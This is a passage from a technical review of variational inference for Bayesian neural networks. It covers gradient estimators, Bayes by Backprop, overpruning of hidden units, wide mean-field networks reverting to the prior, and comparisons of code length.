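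Melis and colleagues question whether the averaging is needed. They argue that dropout training fits a family of models at once, which share the same weights but differ in how they make predictions, and that the version with no randomness fits best. When they gradually reduced the dropout probability used for prediction in a trained language model, its fit to the training data kept improving until the probability reached zero.

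## How much of the poor accuracy came from noisy and biased gradients?

Graves's method estimated two gradients for every weight, one for its mean and one for its variance. Both estimates were noisy, but only the one for the variance was biased, meaning wrong on average. If these errors kept training from reaching the best mean-field Gaussian, the poor scores of 2015 are weak evidence about how good that Gaussian is. From 2015 onwards, several groups removed the bias or reduced the noise, and some repeated the regression tests.

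### Squared gradients in place of curvature

The right amount of noise for a weight depends on the curvature of the loss, but Graves used the squared gradient instead. This substitution goes wrong in the earlier model with a single weight $w$ and an assumed noise variance of 1. The loss for one observation $y$ is $\tfrac12(y-w)^2$ plus a constant. Its second derivative is 1 for every $y$, while its squared first derivative is the squared residual, $(y-w)^2$, which depends on how well the model fits.

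With 100 observations, the data should therefore contribute a precision of 100. Under Graves's rule they contribute the sum of the squared residuals instead. The table assumes a prior of $N(0,1)$ and leaves out a small term that comes from the weight's own variance:

| Mean squared residual | Data precision, Graves's rule | Correct data precision | Weight's standard deviation, Graves's rule | Correct standard deviation |
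|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 400 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1 | about 100 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | about 25 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The rule is correct when the residuals are as large as the model assumes. Graves expected it to become more accurate as the error fell, but in this example that holds only until the mean squared residual reaches 1. If the residuals shrink further, the rule makes the weight too uncertain.

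Fitting the noise variance to the residuals would remove the bias in this example, but not necessarily in a network. Suppose a hidden unit is active only on cases that the network predicts badly. The squared gradients of its weights will be too large even if the noise variance is right on average, so the variances of those weights will end up too small. The loss of a nonlinear network can also have negative curvature, which squared gradients can't represent. Graves's rule therefore never converges to a variance larger than the prior's, even where a wider Gaussian would have a lower free energy.

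The bias does not obviously explain the large errors on the yacht and energy data. When a network fits badly, the rule makes the weights too precise, which brings training closer to ordinary backpropagation. Backpropagation did much better than Graves's method on both datasets.

### The reparameterised gradient

An unbiased gradient for the variance needs nothing beyond ordinary backpropagation. Write the weight as $w=\mu+\sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. The expected loss is then

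$$\mathbb{E}_q[L(w)]=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[L(\mu+\sigma\epsilon)\big].$$

The distribution of $\epsilon$ doesn't depend on $\mu$ or $\sigma$, so we can differentiate inside the average:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}_q[L]}{\partial\mu}=\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[L'(w)\big],\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}_q[L]}{\partial\sigma}=\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[\epsilon\,L'(w)\big].$$

If the loss curves upwards, its slope tends to be higher when $\epsilon$ is positive than when it is negative, so the product $\epsilon L'(w)$ is positive on average. Integration by parts gives $\mathbb{E}[\epsilon L'(w)]=\sigma\,\mathbb{E}[L''(w)]$, so averaging the product and dividing by $\sigma$ gives the average curvature without computing a second derivative.

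For one observation in the example above, $L'(w)=(\mu-y)+\sigma\epsilon$. When we multiply by $\epsilon$ and average, the residual term becomes zero, leaving $\sigma$. Summing over the 100 observations gives $100\sigma$, which corresponds to a data precision of 100 however large the residuals are.

The disadvantage is noise. Take an observation with a residual of 2 and a weight whose standard deviation is 0.1, and express both estimates as gradients with respect to the variance:

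| Estimate from one sample | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 0.5 | – |
| Graves's squared gradient | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Reparameterised gradient | 0.5 | 10 |

Graves's gradient estimate is four times too large but hardly varies. The unbiased estimate is so noisy here that it would take about 2,500 samples to make it as steady. Switching to the unbiased estimate therefore doesn't guarantee better training, especially in a short run.

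### Bayes by Backprop

Researchers had used reparameterised gradients mainly for models with random hidden units. Blundell and colleagues, in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, applied them to the weights, which are far more numerous, and called the method Bayes by Backprop. It minimises the average of

$$f=\log q(w)-\log p(w)-\log p(D\mid w),$$

which is the variational free energy. One step goes as follows:

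1. Draw standard Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ for every weight.
2. Set $w=\mu+\sigma\epsilon$, with $\sigma=\log(1+e^{\rho})$. Training adjusts $\rho$ instead of $\sigma$, which keeps the standard deviation positive.
3. Run the network with these weights and use backpropagation to find $\partial f/\partial w$.
4. Move $\mu$ a small distance against $\;\dfrac{\partial f}{\partial w}+\dfrac{\partial f}{\partial \mu}$.
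5. Move $\rho$ a small distance against $\;\dfrac{\partial f}{\partial w}\,\dfrac{\epsilon}{1+e^{-\rho}}+\dfrac{\partial f}{\partial \rho}$.

The step estimates the complexity cost from the same sampled weights as the error cost, instead of using the exact formula for Gaussians. Blundell and colleagues found that sampling performed no better or worse than the exact formula when both were possible, but sampling works with any prior whose density can be computed. Their prior was a mixture of a broad Gaussian and a very narrow one, both centred on zero, which favours many weights near zero and a few large ones.

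They tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, using networks with two hidden layers. They trained on 50,000 images, chose settings on another 10,000, and measured the percentage of errors on a further 10,000:

| Training method | 400 units per layer | 800 units | 1,200 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.83 | 1.84 | 1.88 |
| Dropout | 1.51 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
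| Bayes by Backprop, Gaussian prior | 1.82 | 1.99 | 2.04 |
| Bayes by Backprop, mixture prior | 1.36 | 1.34 | 1.32 |

With the mixture prior, the method was about as accurate as dropout. An error rate of 1.3% on 10,000 images varies by about 0.11 points by chance, so the differences between them are not convincing. With a Gaussian prior, the same unbiased gradients did no better than ordinary training, and slightly worse in the larger networks. Unbiased gradients alone did not make variational inference competitive on this task. The prior mattered more. Blundell and colleagues considered 27 combinations of settings for the mixture. Each update also took about twice as long as one with dropout.

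Like Graves, they also tried learning the prior's parameters during training, but this gave worse results. They attributed this to the prior having few parameters, which can change much faster than the distribution over the weights. The prior quickly fits the poor initial weights, and the complexity term then penalizes moving the weights away from them. Hinton and van Camp had a similar problem in 1993, when all the weights became equal. Graves, by contrast, had reported a small gain on speech from an adaptive prior.

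### One weight sample for a whole minibatch

Most neural network training uses minibatches, which are small groups of examples whose gradients the optimiser averages before each update. The easiest way to add weight noise is to draw one set of weights for the whole minibatch. The same noise then affects every example's gradient, so averaging over the examples does not remove it.

Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, worked out how much noise this causes. If $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$, and we estimate the total over $N$ training examples from a minibatch of $M$, the variance of the estimate is

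$$N^2\left(\frac{1}{M}\,\mathrm{Var}[L_i]+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\mathrm{Cov}[L_i,L_j]\right).$$

The variance term shrinks as the minibatch grows, but the covariance term doesn't. Suppose the variance is 1, the covariance is 0.1 and the minibatch has 100 examples. Independent weight samples would give a total variance of $0.01N^2$, while a shared sample would give $0.109N^2$, about eleven times as much. Increasing the minibatch to 1,000 examples would lower the shared-sample figure only to $0.101N^2$.

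Drawing separate weights for each example removes the covariance but is very slow. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units would need a million random numbers per example, and the computer could no longer process the whole minibatch with one matrix multiplication. Kingma and colleagues avoided this with local reparameterisation, which samples each unit's total input instead of its weights. As in Hinton and van Camp's 1993 calculation, independent Gaussian weights make that total Gaussian, with a mean and variance that are easy to compute. The layer then needs only 1,000 random numbers per example. Unlike the 1993 calculation, this also works in deeper networks, because sampling passes ordinary numbers on to the next layer. The method is exact when each weight acts only once per example. In a recurrent network like the one Graves trained, the same weight acts at every time step, so drawing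 new noise at each step would not amount to sampling one set of weights.

Kingma and colleagues measured the variance of the gradients in an MNIST network with three hidden layers, using minibatches of 1,000. They trained it with variational dropout, in which each weight's standard deviation is proportional to its mean and training learns the proportion:

| Sampling method | Top layer, after 10 passes | Top layer, after 100 passes | Bottom layer, after 10 passes | Bottom layer, after 100 passes |
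|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight sample per minibatch | 49,000 | 4,300 | 850 | 330 |
| Separate weights for each example | 14,000 | 2,600 | 430 | 250 |
| Sampled total inputs | 7,800 | 1,200 | 190 | 110 |
| No weight noise | 2,800 | 59 | 130 | 9 |

Sampling the total inputs reduced the gradient variance three- to sixfold compared with a shared sample of the weights. About a factor of two came from using fewer random numbers, which makes the effect of each one easier to detect. The rest came from removing the covariance between examples. That covariance must have been small, only about 0.25% of the variance, because giving each example its own weights reduced the variance by at most a factor of 3.5. After 100 passes through the data, even the best method had 12 to 20 times the variance of training without weight noise.

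The gain in speed was larger. Sampling total inputs instead of separate weights for each example cut the time for a pass through the data from 1,635 seconds to 7.4 seconds.

On MNIST, Kingma and colleagues found that variational dropout was at least as accurate as ordinary dropout at every network size they tried, with the clearest advantage in small networks. But the most accurate version scaled the complexity penalty down to a third, which they said seemed to prevent underfitting. The best result therefore came from weakening the variational objective, not from minimising it more precisely. They also had to cap the noise on each weight, because training got stuck at high noise levels, where the gradients varied too much for it to escape. In their introduction, they acknowledged that Bayesian methods had "not yet been shown to outperform simpler methods such as dropout", even with the newer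 gradient estimators.

The shared-sample problem is specific to these later implementations. Graves drew new weights for each training sequence and updated the network after each one, and Hernández-Lobato and Adams also updated after every case in 2015, so covariance between examples can't explain either set of results. Each update still had the full noise of one weight sample and one training case, which a small learning rate can average out only over many updates. This noise would have hurt accuracy most on the smallest datasets, which had the fewest updates.

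### Repeating the regression tests

Bui and colleagues came closest to repeating the 2015 comparison with an unbiased gradient. They used the same datasets, splits and network sizes, and kept the mean-field Gaussian. The RMSE fell from 6.89 to 1.30 on yacht, from 4.32 to 2.67 on Boston, from 7.13 to 4.99 on a dataset of concrete strengths, and from 2.65 to 2.50 on energy. These reductions closed 98% of the gap to the 2015 errors of ordinary backpropagation on yacht and all of it on Boston, but only 10% on energy. The mean-field network that reached 0.50 on energy in 2019 suggests that even there the obstacle was training rather than the Gaussian.

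However, Bui and colleagues changed more than the gradient. They fixed the prior variance at 1, whereas Graves had adapted it, and they trained the networks separately with their own software. Some of their other figures are also hard to believe. They report an error of 1.15 years on the song data, where every method in the 2015 comparison had an error of about 9. A scaling mistake could explain the difference, and that possibility makes the rest of their results less certain.

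They also found that accurate mean predictions didn't guarantee good uncertainty estimates. In a task using 60,000 organic molecules, the variational network had to predict how efficiently each would convert sunlight into power. Its mean predictions were accurate, but its log-likelihood was poor.

*Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wu, Nowozin and colleagues, 2018) provides a cleaner test of gradient noise by removing random sampling from training. The method treats the total inputs to each layer as jointly Gaussian, which is reasonable when each input is a sum of many small contributions, and uses formulas to calculate the means and covariances for the next layer. At the output, another formula gives the expected log-likelihood. Unlike PBP, the method minimises the variational free energy, so repeated passes over the data don't make the variances too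 small.

The approximate formulas agreed well with 20,000 random samples in networks with 25 or more units per layer, but poorly in a five-layer network with only five units per layer. Keeping all the covariances took about as long as drawing 300 weight samples. Keeping only the variances took about as long as drawing one sample and scored nearly as well.

Wu and colleagues trained to convergence on nine of the ten datasets, again with mean-field Gaussians. In some networks the noise variance was constant, as in 2015. In others the network predicted a different noise variance for each input. They also trained the second kind with reparameterised gradients, using ten weight samples per update. The table gives the test log-likelihoods beside the 2015 figures for Graves's method:

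| Dataset | Graves, constant noise | Deterministic, constant noise | Sampled, varying noise | Deterministic, varying noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | −3.44 | −1.41 | −0.68 | −0.47 |
| Boston | −2.90 | −2.58 | −2.46 | −2.41 |
| Energy | −2.39 | −2.09 | −1.03 | −1.01 |
| Concrete | −3.39 | −3.23 | −3.07 | −3.06 |
| Wine | −0.98 | −0.96 | −0.92 | −0.90 |
| Kin8nm | 0.90 | 1.01 | 1.14 | 1.13 |
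| Power plant | −2.89 | −2.82 | −2.80 | −2.80 |
| Naval | 3.73 | 5.84 | 5.94 | 6.29 |
| Protein | −2.99 | −2.94 | −2.87 | −2.85 |

The last two columns isolate the effect of sampling noise, because both use the same model and prior. Removing the noise changed the log-likelihood by 0.05 or less on seven of the nine datasets, and raised it by 0.21 on yacht and 0.35 on naval. Wu and colleagues expected even these differences to disappear with enough samples and training time, or with a learning rate that falls during training. Gradient noise mainly made training slower, which matters a great deal in a comparison limited to 40 passes.

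With constant noise, the deterministic method beat the 2015 score for Graves's method on every dataset. On the four datasets where Graves's method had trailed PBP most, it closed all of the gap on yacht, 97% on Boston, 86% on energy and 70% on concrete. On the other five, it scored higher than PBP. These percentages are upper limits on what better gradients contributed, because Wu and colleagues also trained for longer and gave each layer its own prior variance. Neither they nor Bui and colleagues ran Graves's squared-gradient rule for as long as their own methods, so how much of the gap came from the rule's bias remains unknown.

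Letting the noise vary with the input raised the log-likelihood by 1.08 on energy and 0.94 on yacht, a much larger effect than removing the sampling noise. This change improves the model rather than the inference, and comparisons between methods can easily confuse the two. Tomczak, Swaroop and Turner, in *Neural Network Ensembles and Variational Inference Revisited*, found that earlier work favouring ensembles had changed both the model and the inference method. Ensembles average the predictions of several separately trained networks. In their own comparison, variational inference did better than ensembles, and combining the two did better still.

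By 2019 mean-field inference had a good reputation on these datasets. *‘In-Between’ Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) describes the method's performance in nonlinear regression as state of the art, and says that with reparameterised gradients it often beats PBP and ensembles and is competitive with MC dropout.

### The prior remained a problem

Wu and colleagues still called variational inference for neural networks "fragile", because it needed careful starting values and a carefully tuned prior as well as steady gradients. Unlike Blundell and colleagues, they had some success with learning the prior during training. For a layer with $k$ weights, they set the prior variance to

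$$s=\frac{\sum_i(\sigma_i^2+\mu_i^2)+20}{k+4}.$$

Without the added 20 and 4, this would be Graves's rule with the prior mean fixed at zero. These terms come from a broad distribution over the prior variance, and they stop the variance from shrinking to near zero in a small layer. With 50 weights, $s$ can't fall below 0.37, however small the weights become.

With deterministic gradients, this rule did about as well as a fixed prior tuned separately for each dataset, or slightly better. With sampled gradients, it lowered the log-likelihood on yacht from −0.56 to −0.68 and on naval from 6.00 to 5.94, but made little difference on the other datasets. An adaptive prior may therefore be riskier when the gradients are noisy, though two datasets are weak evidence.

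Poor accuracy persisted in larger networks even with better gradients. In *Collapsed Variational Bounds for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Tomczak, Swaroop and colleagues reported that underfitting caused poor predictions and that the results were very sensitive to the prior. To remedy this, they gave the prior's parameters their own distribution, as Barber and Bishop had done in 1998.

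## Why did variational training switch off hidden units and underfit?

Better gradients bring training closer to the Gaussian with the lowest free energy, but that Gaussian may still underfit, meaning that it fits the training data poorly. In many networks, most hidden units also stop contributing to the output. This is called overpruning when the exact posterior would have kept those units in use.

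### The cost of keeping a hidden unit

In a network for the Boston house prices, each hidden unit has 14 incoming weights (13 inputs and a bias) and one outgoing weight. Suppose that every weight has the prior $N(0,1)$ and that training gives it the approximate posterior $N(0.5,\,0.1^2)$. Its complexity cost is

$$\log\frac{1}{0.1}+\frac{0.1^2-1+0.5^2}{2}=1.93\text{ nats},$$

so the whole unit costs 29 nats. Training can instead switch the unit off by fixing its outgoing weight near zero, at $N(0,\,0.01^2)$, which costs 4.1 nats. The incoming weights no longer affect the output, so they can return to the prior at no cost. The unit therefore survives only if it improves the fit by about 25 nats.

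With 455 training cases and a noise level fitted to the data, a hidden unit must cut the expected squared error by about 10% to gain 25 nats. If each of 50 units did that in turn, less than half a percent of the original error would remain, which is impossible with data as noisy as house prices. With 41,000 training cases, a unit would need to cut the error by only about 0.1% for the same gain.

Only 0.125 of the 1.93 nats comes from moving the mean to 0.5, and the rest comes from the weight's precision. Halving the size of every weight would therefore reduce the penalty only slightly, whereas switching the unit off would remove most of it.

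If an unneeded unit's weights all stayed at the prior, they would add nothing to the complexity cost, but the outgoing weight would add noise to every prediction. If the unit's average squared output is 0.4 and the noise variance is 0.1, this would raise the error cost by 910 nats over the 455 cases. Under the exact posterior, many outgoing weights can vary widely together as long as their contributions cancel on the training data, so the noise can be avoided without fixing each weight near zero. A mean-field Gaussian treats the weights as independent, so their variations can't cancel in this way and each weight has to be precise.

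MacKay described the same effect in small models in 2001. It appears even in a network with one hidden unit. Let the output be $vu$, the product of an outgoing and an incoming weight, each with the prior $N(0,1)$, and let the noise variance be 1. After two observations that average 1, the best mean-field Gaussian has both means at exactly zero, so it predicts zero, while the exact posterior predicts about 0.44. After four such observations, the mean-field prediction is 0.50 and the exact one about 0.62. Poor optimisation does not explain the low mean-field predictions, because there is only one optimum with two observations, and the two mirror-image optima with four observations make the same prediction.

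Assuming independence can also produce confidence that the data don't support. *Technical Report for Biases in Variational Learning* considers two yes-or-no unknowns that tend to agree, with nothing to favour either answer. If they agree 95% of the time, the report's formula gives each unknown a probability of about 0.92 of having the same particular answer, when the correct probability is 0.5.

### Trippe and Turner's experiments

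Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared three Gaussian families on six of the regression datasets from the 2015 comparison. They used networks with 50 hidden units and the S-shaped tanh function. The simplest family had independent weights with fixed variances, which amounts to ordinary weight noise. The mean-field family had a learned variance for each weight, and the largest family also had learned covariances between weights in the same layer. Each family contains the one before it, so with the same prior the larger family can always reach a free energy at least as low.

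The test log-likelihoods did not follow that order. The table also gives two methods that train a single set of weights:

| Dataset | Early stopping | Weight decay | Fixed weight noise | Mean-field | Full covariance within layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −2.53 | −2.68 | −2.54 | −2.62 | −2.89 |
| Concrete | −3.55 | −4.29 | −3.07 | −3.00 | −3.24 |
| Energy | −0.62 | −0.76 | −0.58 | −0.57 | −1.16 |
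| Power plant | −2.78 | −2.78 | −2.78 | −2.79 | −2.83 |
| Wine | −1.55 | −1.01 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| Yacht | −0.95 | −1.14 | −0.70 | −1.00 | −2.26 |

Among the three variational methods, fixed noise did best on four datasets and mean-field on two. Full covariance did worst on all six, though by only 0.01 on the wine dataset.

The poor results for full covariance may partly reflect training difficulties. Trippe and Turner could not use local reparameterisation for that family, so its gradients were probably noisier. They also tuned the prior separately for each method, so the final free energies cannot be compared. The advantage of fixed noise over mean-field is small on every dataset except yacht, where it is 0.30 with standard errors of 0.08 and 0.10. Some of the advantage may come from how the noise levels were set, because Trippe and Turner chose the fixed level by its performance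 on held-out data, whereas the mean-field variances came from minimising the free energy.

Tracking one mean-field network during training on Boston gives stronger evidence of overpruning. Its estimated free energy fell throughout, but its predictive log-likelihood improved at first and then got worse on both the training and test data. Overfitting would have made only the test results worse. By the end, 39 of the 50 units had outgoing weights whose learned distributions were concentrated near zero and incoming weights whose distributions matched the prior.

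Trippe and Turner then checked whether a poor starting point or an unsuitable model had caused the pruning. They drew the weights of a 50-unit network from the prior, used that network to generate 5, 25 or 100 noisy observations, and started mean-field training at the true weights with very small variances. As the variances grew, many units still switched off. The fitted functions had a few steps, one for each surviving unit, instead of the variety the prior allows. Fewer units switched off with more data. With only five observations, most of the outgoing weights should have remained very uncertain, but training concentrated their distributions tightly around zero.

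Weight noise of fixed size prevents training from switching off hidden units. Training can't make a unit's outgoing weight precise or return its incoming weights to the prior's variance, so switching the unit off has no benefit.

### Is pruning useful compression?

Blundell and colleagues found that they could remove 98% of the weights in a network trained on handwritten digits while the error rose only from 1.24% to 1.39%. Trippe and Turner read this as a likely sign of overpruning, and noted that a simpler kind of weight noise had been at least as accurate. They called the behaviour "a shortcoming of variational inference rather than a feature", and interpreted later work on sparse and compressed networks the same way.

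Others have pruned networks on purpose. *Structural learning and local minima* describes automatic pruning as a way to let variational learning choose the number of units and remove unnecessary connections. It attributes this pruning to scarce data, which leave some directions in weight space undetermined, and a posterior with independent weights tends to return those directions to the prior. Beckers, van Erp and colleagues (2022), in *Principled Pruning of Bayesian Neural Networks through Variational Free Energy Minimization*, compare all the smaller versions of a model without evaluating each one from scratch. *Efficient Model Compression for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) traces a line of work from variational dropout, in which learning a separate noise level for each weight or unit can produce a sparse network. The practical results can be very good. *Minimal Random Code Learning* reports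 the best test performance for a given memory budget on two standard image benchmarks.

These results, like Graves's pruning of his speech network, show that the trained networks didn't need the weights that were removed. They don't show whether a network that had kept using those weights would have predicted better. On Boston, the worsening training fit suggests that it would have. For a large network with plenty of data, the lost units may be redundant, and someone who needs a small network has good reason to remove them. But units that switch off early in training may do so before the network has learned to use them.

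### Wide networks can ignore the data

If each hidden unit adds a penalty that it must offset by improving the fit, adding units can make the fit worse. Coker, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, proved an extreme case for regression with one hidden layer. As the number of hidden units grows, the mean prediction of the best mean-field Gaussian tends to zero, whatever the data. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, extended the result to any depth and to the whole predictive distribution, which tends to the prior predictive distribution. By contrast, the exact posterior's predictions in the same limit become those of a Gaussian process fitted to the data.

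The theorem assumes a fixed dataset, Gaussian noise of constant variance, and independent $N(0,1)$ priors. In a network with $M$ units per layer, the sum of the units' contributions is divided by $\sqrt M$, which keeps the prior over functions about the same at every width. The activation function must have a bounded slope and be odd, meaning that $\phi(-z)=-\phi(z)$. Tanh and linear units qualify, and a version of the theorem that allows for an output bias also covers the logistic function. The argument has three steps:

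1. The prior is itself a mean-field Gaussian, with zero complexity cost. The best approximation must do at least as well, so its complexity cost can't exceed the error cost it saves relative to the prior. For a fixed dataset, that saving has a limit that doesn't depend on the width.
2. The complexity cost is at least half the sum of the squared weight means. Limiting the cost therefore limits all the means together, however many weights there are.
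3. With an odd activation, a unit whose incoming weights have zero means has an average output of zero. To contribute to the mean prediction, a unit therefore needs nonzero means on both its incoming and outgoing weights.

For a linear network with one input equal to 1 and no hidden biases, these steps give a simple bound. If the means of unit $i$'s incoming and outgoing weights are $a_i$ and $b_i$, then

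$$\big|\mathbb{E}_q[f]\big|=\frac{1}{\sqrt M}\Big|\sum_i a_ib_i\Big|\le\frac{1}{2\sqrt M}\sum_i(a_i^2+b_i^2)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}{\sqrt M},$$

where $p$ is the prior. If the data can justify a complexity cost of at most 100 nats, the mean prediction can't exceed 10 with 100 units, 1 with 10,000, or 0.1 with a million.

With Gaussian noise, once the mean and variance of the predictions approach those of the prior, the error cost is barely lower than it would be under the prior. At the optimum, the complexity cost can't exceed that reduction, so it must tend to zero too. For some other likelihoods, including the logistic one used in classification, the 2022 paper proves only that the mean and variance of the network's output revert to those of the prior.

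Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. A ReLU unit has a positive average output even when its incoming weights have zero means. Giving every outgoing weight a mean of $1/\sqrt M$ therefore changes the mean prediction while adding a total of half a nat to the KL divergence from the prior, at any width. Coker and colleagues used this to construct a dataset on which wide ReLU networks don't revert to the prior. But on every dataset they tried, their ReLU networks fitted the data worse as width increased. It was unclear whether those networks were converging to the prior.

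The theorem doesn't establish how wide is too wide in practice. On a dataset of two points with target values of −1 and 1, tanh networks with more than 1,000 units stayed within about 0.01 of the prior's mean prediction, far closer than the general bound guaranteed. The guarantee requires wider networks for larger datasets, and with one hidden layer the width must grow faster than the square of the number of cases. For 455 cases that square is about 207,000, so the theorem can't by itself explain what happened in a network with 50 units.

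### What happens to an unused unit

In Trippe and Turner's network, the outgoing weights of the unused units became very precise. In a very wide network of the kind that Coker and colleagues studied, they return to the prior instead. The scaling by $\sqrt M$ explains the difference, because it reduces the noise that each unused unit adds. If an unused unit's average squared output is $c$, the best variance $s^2$ for its outgoing weight satisfies

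$$\frac{1}{s^2}=1+\frac{Nc}{\sigma^2M},$$

where $N$ is the number of cases and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. With the values used earlier, 455 cases, $c=0.4$ and $\sigma^2=0.1$, the standard deviation $s$ is 0.16 at a width of 50, 0.60 at 1,000 and 0.99 at 100,000. Without the scaling it is 0.02 at any width. Narrower networks therefore silence their unused units, while very wide ones leave them at the prior.

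A network with silenced units loses much of the variety in its functions, so its predictions can be too certain, while a very wide network's predictions stay as uncertain as the prior's, even where there are data. In both cases, using the units would increase the penalty for departing from the prior by more than the better fit would reduce the rest of the loss.

In the 2021 experiments, starting from very small variances and from weights already trained to fit the data had "little impact on the overall results", which suggests that the optimiser was not the only cause.

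### Paying separately for weights that share a job

Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022), in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, studied why the complexity penalty becomes so large when extra weights add nothing to what the model can represent. They argue that many settings of the weights make identical predictions, and a mean-field Gaussian is penalized for singling out some of them.

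They worked this out exactly for a model whose output is the average of $K$ weights. Raising one weight and lowering another by the same amount doesn't change the output. If each weight has the prior $N(0,K)$, the average has the prior $N(0,1)$ for every $K$. After four observations equal to 1, with noise variance 1, the exact posterior for the average is $N(0.8,\,0.2)$, as in the earlier example with a single weight.

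A mean-field Gaussian can reproduce this exactly by giving every weight the distribution $N(0.8,\,K/5)$. The trouble is the complexity cost:

| Number of weights $K$ | Complexity cost of matching the exact predictions (nats) | Variance of the average under the best mean-field Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 4.37 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 40.8 | 0.96 |

A mean-field Gaussian can match the exact predictions, but doing so reduces the error cost by only 3.52 nats relative to the prior. With ten weights, that Gaussian therefore has a higher free energy than the prior, which ignores the data. Training produces wider distributions instead, and the variance of the average moves towards the prior's value of 1.

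Kurle and colleagues call the unnecessary part of the penalty the "invariance gap". It is the difference in free energy between the mean-field Gaussian and a distribution that makes the same predictions but spreads over all the equivalent settings. In this example, the gap is about $0.4(K-1)$ nats when the predictions are right. It disappears if the Gaussian returns to the prior, which pushes training toward the prior.

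Swapping hidden units also creates equivalent settings, but it matters less. With 50 distinct tanh units there are $50!\times2^{50}$ copies of each solution. Covering one copy instead of all can add at most the logarithm of that number, 183 nats. If 39 units are switched off, those units become interchangeable, and this maximum falls to about 49 nats. The saving is 3.4 nats per unused unit, a small part of the 25 nats in the opening example. Weights that compensate for each other continuously are probably the larger problem.

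In the averaging model, the mean prediction stays at 0.8 and only the variance is wrong. Zhang and Randrianarisoa explain that in a network the mean prediction is wrong too, because the weights of successive layers combine nonlinearly. This happened in the one-unit example, where the output depended on the product of two weights.

*Bayes without Underfitting* (2024) gives a similar explanation for underfitting on data with little noise. It proposes projecting the approximate posterior onto the directions in which the weights can move without changing the training predictions, so that sampling weights from it no longer worsens the fit to the training data. Kurle and colleagues had suggested correcting the objective instead, but found no efficient way to do so for networks with several layers.

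### Reducing the weight of the complexity cost

A simpler remedy is to multiply the complexity cost by a factor $\eta$ below 1. Huix, Durmus and colleagues (2022), in *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks*, worked out how this factor should depend on the size of the network and the dataset. For $N$ cases and $M$ hidden units in a single layer, they found that both parts of the objective continue to matter only if

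$$\eta=\tau\,\frac{N}{M},$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that the user chooses. Doubling the width should therefore halve the weight of the complexity cost. Without such a correction, they proved that the approximate posterior returns to the prior as the network gets wider. Their proof covers ReLU units and classification, which the 2022 theorem on wide networks did not fully cover. *Central Limit Theorem for Bayesian Neural Network trained with Variational Inference* (2024) starts from the same collapse.

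However, this version of the collapse is weaker evidence against independent Gaussians, because Huix and colleagues divided the network's output by $M$ instead of $\sqrt M$. With a fixed prior on each weight, the prior over functions then shrinks towards a single function as the width grows, so the exact posterior would also stop depending on a fixed dataset. The prior is enough to cause the failure. Under the $\sqrt M$ scaling, the exact posterior fits the data, so the mean-field approximation is clearly the cause.

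The correction also changes what the method estimates. Since $\eta$ grows with the number of cases, the data never outweigh the prior. In the earlier one-weight example, multiplying the complexity cost by the number of observations would keep the weight's variance at 0.5 regardless of how many observations there were. Huix and colleagues warn that the result is "not related to the usual Bayesian posterior distribution of the model", and that users should interpret its uncertainty carefully. In their experiments with image classifiers, a large $\tau$ reduced accuracy, while a small one gave high accuracy and confident predictions. Zhang and Randrianarisoa note that once the mean has been lost, it isn't obvious which properties of the predictions such a correction can restore.

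### Choosing a model by the bound

Since the negative free energy is a lower bound on the log evidence, it can in principle guide the choice of a prior or a network size. But when training adjusts the prior, the bound can improve because the posterior becomes easier to approximate, even if the data become less probable under the model.

*Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (Ober, 2022) shows this using a linear model with 12 features. A full-covariance Gaussian recovered the correct standard deviation for the prior, 0.155. A mean-field Gaussian gave a worse bound and a standard deviation of only 0.092. Ober suggests that the bound has rarely been used to its full extent for Bayesian neural networks because the usual approximate posteriors are not flexible enough to make it tight.

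The same bias affects the choice of network size. Adding hidden units can loosen the bound even when the exact evidence stays the same, so the method tends to select networks that are too small.

### How well do variational networks compress data?

Hinton and van Camp justified their objective as the length of a message, so there is a direct way to test it: see whether another method can send the same training labels in fewer bits. Blier and Ollivier compared the variational code with a prequential code, which works as follows:

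1. The sender and receiver both have the inputs, and agree on a network, a training procedure and a random seed.
2. The sender transmits the first block of labels, treating every class as equally likely.
3. Both train the same network on those labels.
4. The sender uses the network's predictions to encode the next block, and both then retrain on everything sent so far.
5. They repeat this until the receiver has all the labels, and can train the final network without the sender ever transmitting its weights.

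The table gives the best result for each code:

| Code | MNIST (kilobits) | MNIST test accuracy | CIFAR-10 (kilobits) | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes equally likely | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The paper's text gives somewhat worse figures for the variational code, with 24.1 kilobits and 95.5% accuracy on MNIST and 61.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On either set of figures, the variational code was over five times as long as the prequential one on MNIST and twice as long on CIFAR-10, even though variational training minimises code length.

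The shortest variational codes came from small convolutional networks, as one would expect if every extra unit adds a lot to the code length. The shortest prequential codes came from deeper networks, and on CIFAR-10 the best one also used data augmentation and batch normalisation, which standardises the signals inside the network. A NeurIPS reviewer asked for tests on less familiar datasets and a comparison without explicit regularisation.

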